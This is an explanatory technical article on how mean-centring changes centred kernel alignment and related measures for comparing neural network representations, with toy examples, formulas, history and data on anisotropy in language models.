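# How centring changes comparisons of AI models' internal representations

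## How are two models' internal representations compared, and where does centring come in?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same inputs internally. Researchers use it to find out whether separately trained models develop similar representations, which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, and how much further training changed a model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, count it among the most widely used measures of representational similarity. "Centred" refers to subtracting each model's average activation before comparing them. Leaving out this step can turn a low score into a high one.

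### From neurons to tables of similarities

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, one per neuron. This list is the layer's activation for the input. A language model produces one list for every token, or fragment of text, so the researcher has to pick a token or average over several to get one list per prompt. Stacking the lists for n prompts as rows gives a matrix X with n rows and p columns, where p is the number of neurons in the layer. This matrix is the layer's representation of the prompt set. Running a second model on the same prompts gives a matrix Y, also with n rows but perhaps with a different number of columns.

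Comparing X and Y column by column would be meaningless even if the widths matched, because neurons have no natural order. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. So neuron 12 in one model has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another. Searching for the right pairing does not help much, because a quantity that one model carries in a single neuron may be spread over many neurons in another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which brought CKA to neural networks, describe a 2018 attempt to find groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other through weighted sums. In the intermediate layers, the largest such groups were very small.

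A made-up example with three tiny models and three prompts shows the difficulty. The prompts are requests for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, and instructions on picking a lock.

| Prompt | Model A, two neurons | Model B, two neurons | Model C, one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1, 2 | −1, 2 | 6 |
| Cake | 2, 1 | 0.4, 2.2 | 4 |
| Lock | 3, 3 | −0.6, 4.2 | 5 |

Model B's activations are model A's, all rotated about the origin by about 53 degrees. The three points therefore form the same triangle in both models, even though neither neuron of B behaves like a neuron of A.

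The solution is to compare how each model relates the inputs to one another, rather than comparing neurons. This starts with the dot product of the activations for every pair of prompts, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. In model A, bread and cake give 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. In model B they give (−1)·0.4 + 2·2.2, which is also 4. The full table of these numbers is the Gram matrix, or kernel matrix, K = XXᵀ. It has n rows and n columns however wide the layer is, so models with one neuron and two neurons produce tables of the same size. Models A and B produce the same table.

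Neuroscientists had for years used a similar method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare tables of pairwise distances or similarities across brain regions, individuals and species. RSA and CKA usually give different numbers. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traces the difference to centring, since adding a mean-centring step to RSA makes the two approaches equivalent.

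### The centring matrix, HSIC and CKA

Let K and L be the Gram matrices of two models on the same n prompts. The centring matrix is

H = I − 11ᵀ/n,

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. For three prompts, H has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else. Multiplying X by H subtracts the average activation from every row, and HKH is the Gram matrix of the activations after that subtraction. Model A's average activation is (2, 2). Taking it away leaves (−1, 0) for bread, (0, −1) for cake and (1, 1) for the lock, and the table changes like this:

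| Model A | K: bread | K: cake | K: lock | HKH: bread | HKH: cake | HKH: lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cake | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Lock | 9 | 9 | 18 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

In the raw table, each recipe has a higher similarity to the lock (9) than to the other recipe (4), mostly because the lock prompt has the longest activation. In the centred table, the recipes are more similar to each other than to the lock.

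The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n−1)²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA then divides by the size of each table, so that a model with larger activations does not get a larger score:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, each read as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The factor in front of the trace cancels, so CKA is the same whether that factor is 1/n², as in *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026), or is left out, as in Lu and colleagues.

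The CKA score for models A and B is 1. Model C's centred activations are 1, −1 and 0, so it separates the two recipes and puts the lock halfway between them, quite unlike A. The products of the centred tables for A and C add up to 2, so their HSIC is 2/4 = 0.5. The HSIC of A with itself is 2.5 and that of C with itself is 1, so the CKA for A and C is 0.5/√2.5, or about 0.32.

Uncentred alignment is the same cosine computed without H. It multiplies K and L entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of K and L. For A and C it gives 0.87. Every entry in both raw tables is positive, which alone raises the cosine, even though the two models group the prompts differently.

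### What changes the score and what does not

CKA stays the same under three kinds of change to either model's activations. Rotating or reflecting all the activations together, or reordering the neurons, leaves every dot product unchanged. Multiplying all the activations by one number rescales the whole table of dot products, and the division cancels that. Adding one vector to every activation moves the average by the same vector, so subtracting the average removes it. Klabunde and colleagues list all three properties in their comparison of measures.

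Uncentred alignment has the first two properties but not the third. Centring is the only difference between the two formulas, and the third property is all it adds. So if further training only added the same vector to a model's activations on every prompt, CKA between the model before and after would be exactly 1.

Rescaling is partly a matter of preference. Xiong and colleagues study the centred kernel distance, which compares the same centred tables without the division and so reflects differences in their overall size.

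CKA changes when different directions are stretched by different amounts. Multiplying model A's first neuron by 10 and leaving the second unchanged lowers CKA between the old and new versions from 1 to about 0.80. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated and redundant neurons as further causes of a lower score. Copying a neuron has the same effect on the Gram matrix as multiplying that neuron by √2.

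Researchers have disagreed about whether a measure should be sensitive to such changes. The next layer of a network can undo any invertible linear map of its inputs by adjusting its weights, so a stretched representation can support exactly the same behaviour. Some earlier researchers concluded that a good measure should be unaffected by all such maps. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the best-correlated weighted sums of neurons, has this property. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a measure has this property and a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any two representations whose rows are linearly independent get the same score against any third. With a few hundred prompts and a layer of several thousand neurons, such a measure can distinguish almost nothing. They add that training by gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and that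 networks started from different random weights develop similar large directions of variation. Linear CKA weights each direction by its variance, so two models that compute the same outputs can still score below 1.

### Where the measures came from

These comparisons began outside neural network research. In the 1990s and 2000s, many learning algorithms used a kernel, a function that assigns a similarity to any two inputs, and the user had to choose the kernel. In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed a way to choose one without training anything, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*. For a task with two classes labelled +1 and −1, the ideal table of similarities has +1 where two inputs share a class and −1 where they do not. Their alignment score, which is the uncentred alignment defined above, is the cosine between a kernel's Gram matrix and that ideal table, or between any two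 Gram matrices.

HSIC comes from statistics, where *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) used it to test whether two sets of variables are independent. If the kernels are rich enough, or "universal", a true value of zero implies independence. With the plain dot product, which is not universal, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other, so zero excludes only linear relationships. Covariance is defined using deviations from an average, so HSIC requires centring, even though centring might seem optional in a cosine between two tables.

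Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) combined the two lines of work in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, which followed a shorter 2010 conference version. They centred the kernels before taking the cosine and, based on kernel-selection experiments, called the centring "a critical difference" from the 2001 definition. Later citations do not always distinguish the two definitions. *SOTAlign* (2026), for example, credits centred kernel alignment to Cristianini and colleagues, whose formula does not include the centring matrix H.

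Kornblith and colleagues then applied the centred score to neural networks, noting that its linear form was equivalent to a statistic from 1976, the RV coefficient. Their main evidence was a sanity check on ten image classifiers with identical architecture, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With a sound measure, this should be the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time for linear CKA, 45.4% for linear regression, 22.2% for HSIC without the division, and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the several versions of CCA.

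That strongly supports CKA as a whole, at least on small convolutional networks. On Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every measure did reasonably well, and CCA was among the slightly better ones. The test also provides little evidence about centring in particular, because none of the eleven scores compared was uncentred alignment.

### The short formula

Most people who compute linear CKA never build a Gram matrix. Kornblith and colleagues give an equivalent formula in terms of neurons:

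CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With 10,000 prompts and 1,000 neurons in each model, the Gram matrices have 100 million entries each and XᵀX has one million, so the saving is considerable.

The formula omits H, which is unnecessary when the columns of X and Y already average zero. Kornblith and colleagues state this assumption at the start of their paper but do not repeat it in their summary table of measures, where many readers will look up the formula. The table's next row gives a nonlinear version of CKA with H written out, which could easily lead readers to think that the linear version does not require centring. Klabunde and colleagues explicitly list centred columns as preprocessing for CKA.

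Applying the short formula to raw activations gives uncentred alignment. The code still runs and returns a plausible number between 0 and 1, so the mistake isn't visible in the output. In the example above, the short formula gives 0.87 for models A and C before centring and 0.32 after it.

A quick test on random data probably won't reveal a missing centring step either. The demo code for *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* draws its example matrices from a normal distribution with mean zero, as is common in such tests. The columns of these matrices are already nearly centred, so a function that skips centring returns almost the right answer. Real activations are often not centred. Many networks, for instance, set negative activations to zero, so a neuron's average is above zero unless it always outputs zero.

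Some papers make the centring explicit. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of how much models forget during further training, writes out HKH and HLH before defining the score. Where a paper reports only "linear CKA" and the short formula, a reader has to check the code. The name "CKA" also covers several different computations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined five public code repositories and needed twelve names to distinguish their versions of CKA. The versions differ in the kernel, in how they estimate HSIC, and in whether they return the cosine or the angle, and their scores on the same pair of datasets varied widely. Cloos and colleagues centred the data themselves wherever a package expected it, so a forgotten centring step would add variation beyond those twelve versions.

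## What exactly does double centring remove?

Double centring removes the position of a model's activations relative to the origin, the point at which every neuron outputs zero. It keeps all the distances between the activations. Uncentred alignment depends on both, and when the activations lie far from the origin, their position can account for nearly the whole score.

### Centring the activations or the table

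Because H is symmetric, the centred table is also the table of dot products between the centred activations HX:

HKH = HXXᵀH = (HX)(HX)ᵀ.

Centring the activations and then taking dot products gives the same result as taking dot products first and then double centring the resulting table. Double centring subtracts the row average and the column average from each entry, then adds back the average of the whole table. In model A, bread and lock have a raw similarity of 9. The bread row averages 6, the lock column averages 12 and the whole table averages 8, so the centred entry is 9 − 6 − 12 + 8 = −1.

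Cortes and colleagues state this for kernels in general. Any positive semidefinite kernel is a dot product between features of the inputs, even if nobody computes those features. HKH contains the dot products of these features after subtracting their average.

The centred table still determines every distance between prompts, because the squared distance between two prompts is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice the entry they share. For bread and cake this is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which matches the squared distance between their activations, (1, 2) and (2, 1). A raw table for n prompts has n(n+1)/2 independent entries and a centred one has n(n−1)/2, so centring removes n numbers from each model. One is the squared length of the average activation, which is 8 in model A. The other n − 1 describe how the prompts are spread along its direction.

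Centring twice has the same effect as centring once, because centred activations already average zero. In symbols, HH = H, so H is a projection. It is therefore safe to centre activations before passing them to a CKA function that centres them again. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of whether different models converge on similar representations, centres activations by default for every measure it computes. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a larger family of centring operations, in which HKH is the case where every input has equal weight.

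The projection also removes one dimension. Centred activations sum to zero, so each one is determined by the others, and the activations for n prompts span at most n − 1 directions. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) encounters this limit with orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto another after reducing both to the same number of dimensions. With k centred inputs, that number cannot exceed k − 1. With only two prompts, CKA is 1 for any two models that distinguish them, because there is only one distance to compare.

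Because HH = H, and because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace unchanged,

tr(HKH · HLH) = tr(K · HLH).

Centring one of the two tables is therefore enough in the numerator of CKA, which is why the HSIC formula has H on both sides of L but not of K. In *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, Alvarez centres only the columns of each table and gets the same HSIC.

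The shortcut works only for the numerator. If a researcher takes the cosine between model A's centred table and model C's raw table, the numerator is still 2, but C's table has a size of 77 instead of 2. The score is then 0.008, when the correct CKA is 0.32.

### The three parts of an uncentred score

To see what uncentred alignment measures, write each activation as the model's average activation μ plus a deviation from it. Let Kc = HKH, and let a be the list of dot products between each prompt's deviation and μ. Each entry of a is the projection of that prompt's deviation onto the model's own mean, multiplied by the length of the mean. Then

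Kᵢⱼ = |μ|² + aᵢ + aⱼ + (Kc)ᵢⱼ.

In model A, a is −2 for bread, −2 for cake and 4 for the lock, so the raw similarity between bread and lock is 8 − 2 + 4 − 1 = 9. Let the second model have mean ν, projections b and centred table Lc. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up makes most of the cross terms vanish, because a, b and every row of Kc and Lc sum to zero. What remains is

tr(KL) = n²|μ|²|ν|² + 2n a·b + tr(KcLc).

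Centring keeps only the last term. For models A and C, and for each model with itself, the three parts are:

| Tables compared | Lengths of the means, n²∣μ∣²∣ν∣² | Projections onto the means, 2n a·b | Centred part, tr(KcLc) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1,800 | 0 | 2 | 1,802 |
| A and A | 576 | 144 | 10 | 730 |
| C and C | 5,625 | 300 | 4 | 5,929 |

The totals give the uncentred alignment of 0.87, and the centred parts alone give the CKA of 0.32. The lengths of the two means contribute 1,800 of the 1,802 in the numerator of the uncentred alignment.

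These lengths don't show whether the models organise the prompts alike or which way the means point. Model A's mean is a list of two numbers and model C's is a single number, so their directions can't be meaningfully compared. A base model and its tuned version share the same neurons, so their means' directions can be compared, but |μ|²|ν|² still contains only lengths. Suppose the average activation is perpendicular to all the variation between prompts, and further training reverses its direction. The two raw tables are then identical, so uncentred alignment and CKA are both exactly 1. A high uncentred score is therefore no evidence that two models have the same average activation, which a researcher has to check by comparing the averages themselves.

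The term with a and b is more informative. It is positive when the same prompts lie further than average along the mean in both models, and negative when prompts that lie further than average in one model lie less far than average in the other. Lu and colleagues correctly describe centring as removing "the influence of mean offsets", but this part of the influence differs from prompt to prompt. Centring removes the extra weight that the length of the mean gave to the deviations' components along it. The deviations still include those components, which count in Kc like the components in any other direction.

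When both models' mean activation vectors are long, uncentred alignment approaches 1 for any pair of models. Adding 10 to every neuron's activation in models A and C raises their uncentred alignment from 0.87 to 0.99, while CKA stays at 0.32.

When only one mean is long, the uncentred score can instead be too low. Cortes and colleagues give an example with two classes of points, at −1 and +1, where each point's label equals its position. Their kernel multiplies the positions of two points and adds 1, which has the same effect as adding a neuron that always outputs 1. If the classes are equally large, the labels average zero, so this constant adds nothing to the numerator but increases the denominator. The uncentred alignment between kernel and labels is therefore 0.71, even though the positions match the labels perfectly. Centring removes the constant and gives 1. Because centring can raise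 or lower scores, it can change which of two models looks more like a third.

Double centring is an orthogonal projection on tables, as *Contravariance Theory* notes in one of its proofs. The three parts in each row of the table above therefore add up exactly, and centring never increases the distance between two tables. But centring also shrinks the tables themselves, so their cosine can still fall.

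### Averages over inputs and averages over neurons

Papers use "centring" and "normalising" for several operations that have different effects. CKA subtracts each neuron's average over inputs. A Pearson correlation between two activations subtracts each activation's average over neurons, then divides by the lengths of the remainders. Scaling to unit length only divides each activation by its length, so that dot products become cosines.

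Averaging over neurons makes the result depend on the choice of axes. In model A, bread is (1, 2) and cake is (2, 1). Both have a mean of 1.5, and subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so their correlation is −1. In model B, subtracting each word's mean leaves (−1.5, 1.5) for bread and (−0.9, 0.9) for cake, so their correlation is +1. But model B is model A rotated, and CKA between them is 1. The example is extreme because a correlation over two neurons can only be 1, −1 or undefined, but wide layers have the same problem in a milder form.

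Many RSA studies nevertheless compute correlations of this kind. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, which compares brain regions with layers of AI models, defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the Pearson correlation of the responses to them. It then correlates the upper triangles of two distance tables. The first correlation subtracts an average over the channels within each response, and the second subtracts an average over the pairs of images. CKA subtracts a different average, taken over inputs. The study reports consistent results with CKA, so the choice may matter little for some data.

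### Scaling and centring in different orders

Unit scaling measures directions from the origin, and centring moves the origin, so the order matters. Here are the cosines between model A's three prompts after two different procedures:

| Procedure | Bread and cake | Either recipe and lock |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, then scale | 0 | −0.71 |
| Scale, centre, then scale again | −0.99 | −0.05 |

The lock prompt has the longest activation in model A, but its direction is exactly halfway between those of the two recipes. Scaling before centring discards the lock's extra length, so it ends up almost midway between the recipes, which then look like opposites. Centring first keeps the effect of that length, so the lock ends up on the opposite side of the new origin from both recipes.

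Neither procedure produces activations that both have unit length and average zero. After centring and scaling, model A's average is about −0.1 in each neuron. The same problem arises when researchers align word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) across languages. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018) scales, centres and scales again, so that dot products are guaranteed to be cosines. *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (2019) notes that one round of centring and scaling often doesn't meet both conditions, and repeats the two steps until both hold. In its tests of word translation between English and seven other languages, five rounds gave better accuracy than one round or none.

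Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) used the same sequence in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, which compared 30 representations from text, image and combined models on a set of captioned images. They started with unit-length activations, subtracted each model's average and scaled again. Nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each input's ten closest neighbours that two models have in common, rose for every pair of models.

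The neighbours changed only because the second scaling made the comparison depend on directions from the new origin. Centring alone could not have changed them, because subtracting one vector from every activation changes no distance, and between unit-length activations the closest neighbours by distance are also the closest by cosine. Bangachev and colleagues report the same trend for their other measures, which include CKA. Since CKA already subtracts the average, any gain on it must also come from the scaling. They do not equate a model's bias with its average activation, and say that subtracting the average may remove one dominant component and leave others.

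### From distances to CKA

RSA usually starts from distances, which makes its relation to centring less obvious. The squared distance between two activations is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The Kᵢᵢ part is constant along each row and the Kⱼⱼ part is constant down each column. Double centring removes both, leaving HDH = −2HKH, or

−½HDH = HXXᵀH.

Double centring a table of squared distances gives CKA's centred table, apart from a factor of −2 that cancels in the cosine. Williams established this equivalence between RSA and CKA, first in a workshop paper, *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (2024). Williams notes that mathematicians working on other problems had already published essentially the same identity, but that researchers in neuroscience and deep learning seem to have overlooked it.

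The result holds under three conditions. The distances must come from the kernel by the formula above, which for linear CKA means squared Euclidean distances. Both distance tables must be double centred. The comparison must be a cosine between the full tables, including the diagonal, which is no longer zero after centring. Many versions of RSA fail at least one condition. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), for instance, defines RSA as the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, between tables of unsquared distances. Williams leaves out rank-based versions because they are hard to analyse mathematically. *Contravariance Theory* describes a version that drops the diagonal and subtracts the average of the remaining entries. Standard CKA keeps the diagonal, while debiased CKA, the main measure in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), sets it to zero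 and uses a corrected form of centring.

These choices can change the conclusion. In model A the recipes are the closest pair of prompts, with squared distances of 2, 5 and 5. In model C they are the furthest apart, with 4, 1 and 1. The scores for the two models are:

| Comparison of squared distances | Score for A and C |
|---|---|
| Cosine, no centring | 0.58 |
| Cosine after double centring (linear CKA) | 0.32 |
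| Pearson correlation over the three pairs | −1 |

Centring serves a different purpose for distances than for dot products. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so RSA on these distances has no mean shift to remove. *Representational models*, a paper on methods for analysing brain recordings, gives this independence from the baseline as a reason to prefer such distances. (The cosine distance, 1 − Kᵢⱼ/√(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ), does depend on the baseline.) Uncentred distances are a problem because they are never negative, so the cosine between two models' distance matrices is positive for almost any pair of models.

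Williams shows how large this effect can be. With three points in a plane, the uncentred cosine between two tables of squared distances cannot fall below 1/3. A fourth model that gives both recipes the activation 1 and the lock −2 reaches this minimum when compared with model C. Their CKA is 0, because C only separates the recipes from each other and the fourth model only separates them from the lock. Williams argues that a scale starting at zero is a point in favour of centring, but leaves whether RSA should always include centring to further research.

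### Gaussian kernels

With nonlinear kernels, centring the activations and centring the table are no longer the same. The most common nonlinear choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Because it depends only on distances, subtracting the average activation beforehand changes nothing. A script that centres X, computes Gaussian tables and takes their cosine without H therefore returns an uncentred score.

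The features behind the Gaussian kernel still need centring. Every entry of a Gaussian table is positive, so the average of the features cannot be zero, and HKH subtracts that average. Williams's equivalence also covers this case. Since every diagonal entry is 1, the distance for a pair with kernel value k is 2 − 2k. This distance grows with the ordinary distance between activations but levels off, so far-apart pairs all count as about equally far apart.

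The need for centring is clearest at large bandwidths. When σ is much larger than the distances, the exponential is close to 1 minus its exponent, and

K ≈ 11ᵀ − D/2σ².

As σ grows, every entry approaches 1 in every model, so uncentred alignment approaches 1 for any two models. Centring removes the constant 1s and leaves −HDH/2σ², which by the identity above equals HXXᵀH/σ². The factor 1/σ² cancels in the cosine, so the centred score approaches linear CKA. Alvarez proves this and shows that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². For models A and C, with the bandwidth in multiples of each model's median distance between prompts, the scores are:

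| Bandwidth | Uncentred Gaussian score | Gaussian CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.99997 | 0.32 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.32 |

The uncentred score does not converge to uncentred linear alignment, which is 0.87 for these models. Alvarez gives a smaller example with two inputs, where the uncentred Gaussian score is 1 at every bandwidth but uncentred linear alignment is 3/√14, or about 0.80.

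What counts as a large bandwidth depends on the data. Alvarez defines a model's eccentricity as its largest distance between inputs divided by its median distance, and uses the larger of the two models' values. In experiments with small networks trained on 12 data sets, Gaussian CKA rarely differed noticeably from linear CKA unless the bandwidth, in multiples of the median distance, was below this value. The median eccentricity ranged from about 2 to 25 across data sets and network sizes. With a bandwidth of a quarter of the median distance, the two scores differed by more than 70% for one data set, but for others they stayed close at every bandwidth. In layers with many neurons, distances tend to become similar and eccentricity approaches 1, so a bandwidth of several median distances will give nearly the same score as linear CKA.

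## Can centring reverse which models look alike?

Yes. Centring can turn a model's closest match into its worst one, and a made-up example with four prompts shows how. Two prompts ask for a bread recipe, one in English and one in French. The other two ask how to pick a lock, again one in each language. Models P, Q and R have two neurons each:

| Prompt | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
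| Bread, English | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Bread, French | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Lock, English | 2, −1 | 2, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Lock, French | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 0, −1 |

P and R separate the prompts by topic but not by language, while Q separates them by language but not by topic. The first neuron doesn't distinguish the prompts in any of the models, because it always outputs 2 in P and Q and 0 in R.

### The arithmetic of a reversal

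In P's Gram matrix, two prompts on the same topic have a similarity of 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, and two prompts on different topics have 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. Q's matrix has 5 for prompts in the same language and 3 for prompts in different languages. R's has 1 for the same topic and −1 for different topics. Centring subtracts the 4 that the constant neuron adds to every entry of P's and Q's matrices, which makes P's matrix identical to R's.

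Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the 16 products gives:

| Tables multiplied | Raw | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 256 | 0 |
| P and R | 16 | 16 |
| P with itself, or Q with itself | 272 | 16 |
| R with itself | 16 | 16 |

The uncentred alignment is therefore 256/272, or 0.94, for P and Q and 16/√(272·16), or 0.24, for P and R. CKA is 0/16 = 0 for P and Q and 16/16 = 1 for P and R. By the uncentred score, P is much more similar to Q, which makes a completely different distinction, than to R, which makes the same distinction as P.

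The lengths of the two average activations, the first of the three parts of an uncentred score, supply all of the 256. To see how quickly they take over, let the constant neuron in P and Q output c instead of 2. It then adds c² to every entry, so the product for P and Q is 16c⁴ and the product of either table with itself is 16c⁴ + 16. The uncentred scores are

P and Q: c⁴/(c⁴ + 1)

P and R: 1/√(c⁴ + 1).

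| Constant output c | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.13 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.04 |

The order flips when the average activation has a length of about 1.13. Since the second neuron outputs 1 or −1, this is only slightly larger than the variation around the average.

A long average does not always change the order. If R's first neuron also output 2, the uncentred alignment would be 1 for P and R and 0.94 for P and Q, so the ranking would still be right, although the gap would shrink from 1 to 0.06. More generally, uncentred alignment ranks pairs of models in the same order as CKA if all the models vary by the same amount around equally long averages, and those averages are perpendicular to the variation. A reversal requires models that differ in one of these respects, most obviously in the length of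 their averages relative to their variation.

### Choosing a kernel with and without centring

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh tested the effect on real data in their kernel-selection experiments. Their two-class example, in which uncentred alignment was 0.71 for a kernel that matches the labels perfectly, assumed equally large classes. If a fraction α of the points belongs to one class, the uncentred score is

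√(α² + (1 − α)²).

Uncentred alignment rises to 0.91 when 90% of the points are in one class and to 0.99 when 99% are, even though the kernel separates the classes equally well each time. Centred alignment stays at 1. The uncentred score therefore partly measures how unbalanced the classes are. Cortes and colleagues note that other researchers had encountered versions of this problem, and that some had responded by moving the data relative to the origin.

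They then took five standard data sets and several kernels for each. For every kernel they computed its alignment with the correct answers and the accuracy of a predictor that used it. A useful alignment score should be high for the kernels that predict well. The correlations between alignment and accuracy were:

| Data set | Centred alignment | Uncentred alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematics | 0.96 | 0.86 |
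| Ionosphere | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| German | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| Spambase | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Splice | 0.95 | −0.45 |

On the splice data, which concern DNA sequences, the uncentred score tended to be higher for the less accurate kernels. On the German and Spambase data, centring made almost no difference. The two columns differ only in the centring step, so these results are clean evidence that omitting it can reverse a ranking on real data, but often doesn't. However, the scores compare kernels with labels, so they don't show how often centring would change the ranking of pairs of neural networks.

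Subtracting the average of the whole table from every entry, as an ordinary correlation does, is a simpler correction, but it is not always enough. It works for models P and Q because their constant neurons add the same number to every entry. In general, it removes the length of the average activation but still gives extra weight to differences along that activation's direction. For models A and C in the bread, cake and lock example, the ordinary correlation between the raw tables is 0.01, while CKA is 0.32. Cortes and colleagues reject this correction because it does not correspond to centring the features, which is what matters for a linear predictor.

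### Why language models have long average activations

Language models are a case where the centring step should matter, because their average activations are often very long. Researchers usually describe this as anisotropy, meaning that the activations point in similar directions instead of spreading out evenly around the origin. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured it in two ways. One was the average cosine between 10,000 random pairs of programs. The other was the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. Both are near 0 when activations spread evenly around the origin and near 1 when they share one dominant direction. Across all layers of three models trained on code, the ranges were:

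| Model | Random-pair cosine | Mean-norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 |

In the example with P, Q and R, the order flips when the mean-norm ratio of P and Q is about 0.75. The ratio is above that in every layer of these three models.

Models for ordinary text have the same property. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. In the layers where different languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In XGLM-4.5B, it dropped to 0.57 in some middle layers. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small experimental one-layer model in which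 the average activation had a length of about 107, compared with about 132 for a typical activation. The average activation also pointed in nearly the same direction for eight different batches of text, with cosines of about 0.99, so it was not an accident of the sample.

Uncentred rankings depend more on how much random-pair cosines differ between models than on how high they are. Suppose each model's variation lies along one direction perpendicular to its average. Two models that make exactly the same distinction between prompts, but have random-pair cosines of 0.57 and 0.99, have an uncentred alignment of about 0.80. Two models that make unrelated distinctions, both with a random-pair cosine of 0.99, score 0.9999. Centred alignment (CKA) is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. If the variation is spread evenly over ten directions, the uncentred gap narrows, but the order is still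 wrong: the matching pair scores 0.97 and the unrelated pair scores above 0.9999.

ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, gives a concrete picture of what a long average hides. The author averaged a middle layer's activations in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, over fantasy stories, then did the same for science fiction and sports stories. Converting each of the three results into the words it most favours gave almost the same list each time, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the model's overall average activation, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and "warrior" and the science fiction list included "interstellar" and "asteroids". The raw averages looked alike because most of their length came from a component common to all text. This is a single illustration, which the author calls anecdotal,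 but subtracting the average was the only change.

Training does not require the average activation to be near zero, and a Transformer's usual normalisation steps do not move it there. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts an average over neurons, not over inputs. It is less clear why the common component becomes so large. Holmström and colleagues list several proposed explanations, including how attention combines information from different tokens and the behaviour of Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

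In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the average activation of a model with 600 million parameters during training. Its length relative to the activations generally grew, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Early in training, the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) both contributed to this growth. Later, most of it came from the feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 XL, ojorgensen found that cosines between activations were low at the start of the network and much higher after the first layer. The layers therefore seem to produce much of the common component themselves, rather than just passing it on from the input.

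Cao and colleagues also found that the average was almost parallel to the largest pattern in the uncentred activations, with a cosine that often approached 1. An uncentred comparison of two such models would therefore mostly compare their averages.

### What happens when researchers also rescale

Centring often comes with another change, which makes its own effect hard to measure, as in the study by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy. Their 30 representations come from 24 models: six language models, six text-embedding models, six image models and six that handle both text and images. Each of the last six provides one representation of the captions and another of the images. The largest models have 4 billion parameters. For language models, the researchers averaged the middle layer's activations over all the tokens in a caption.

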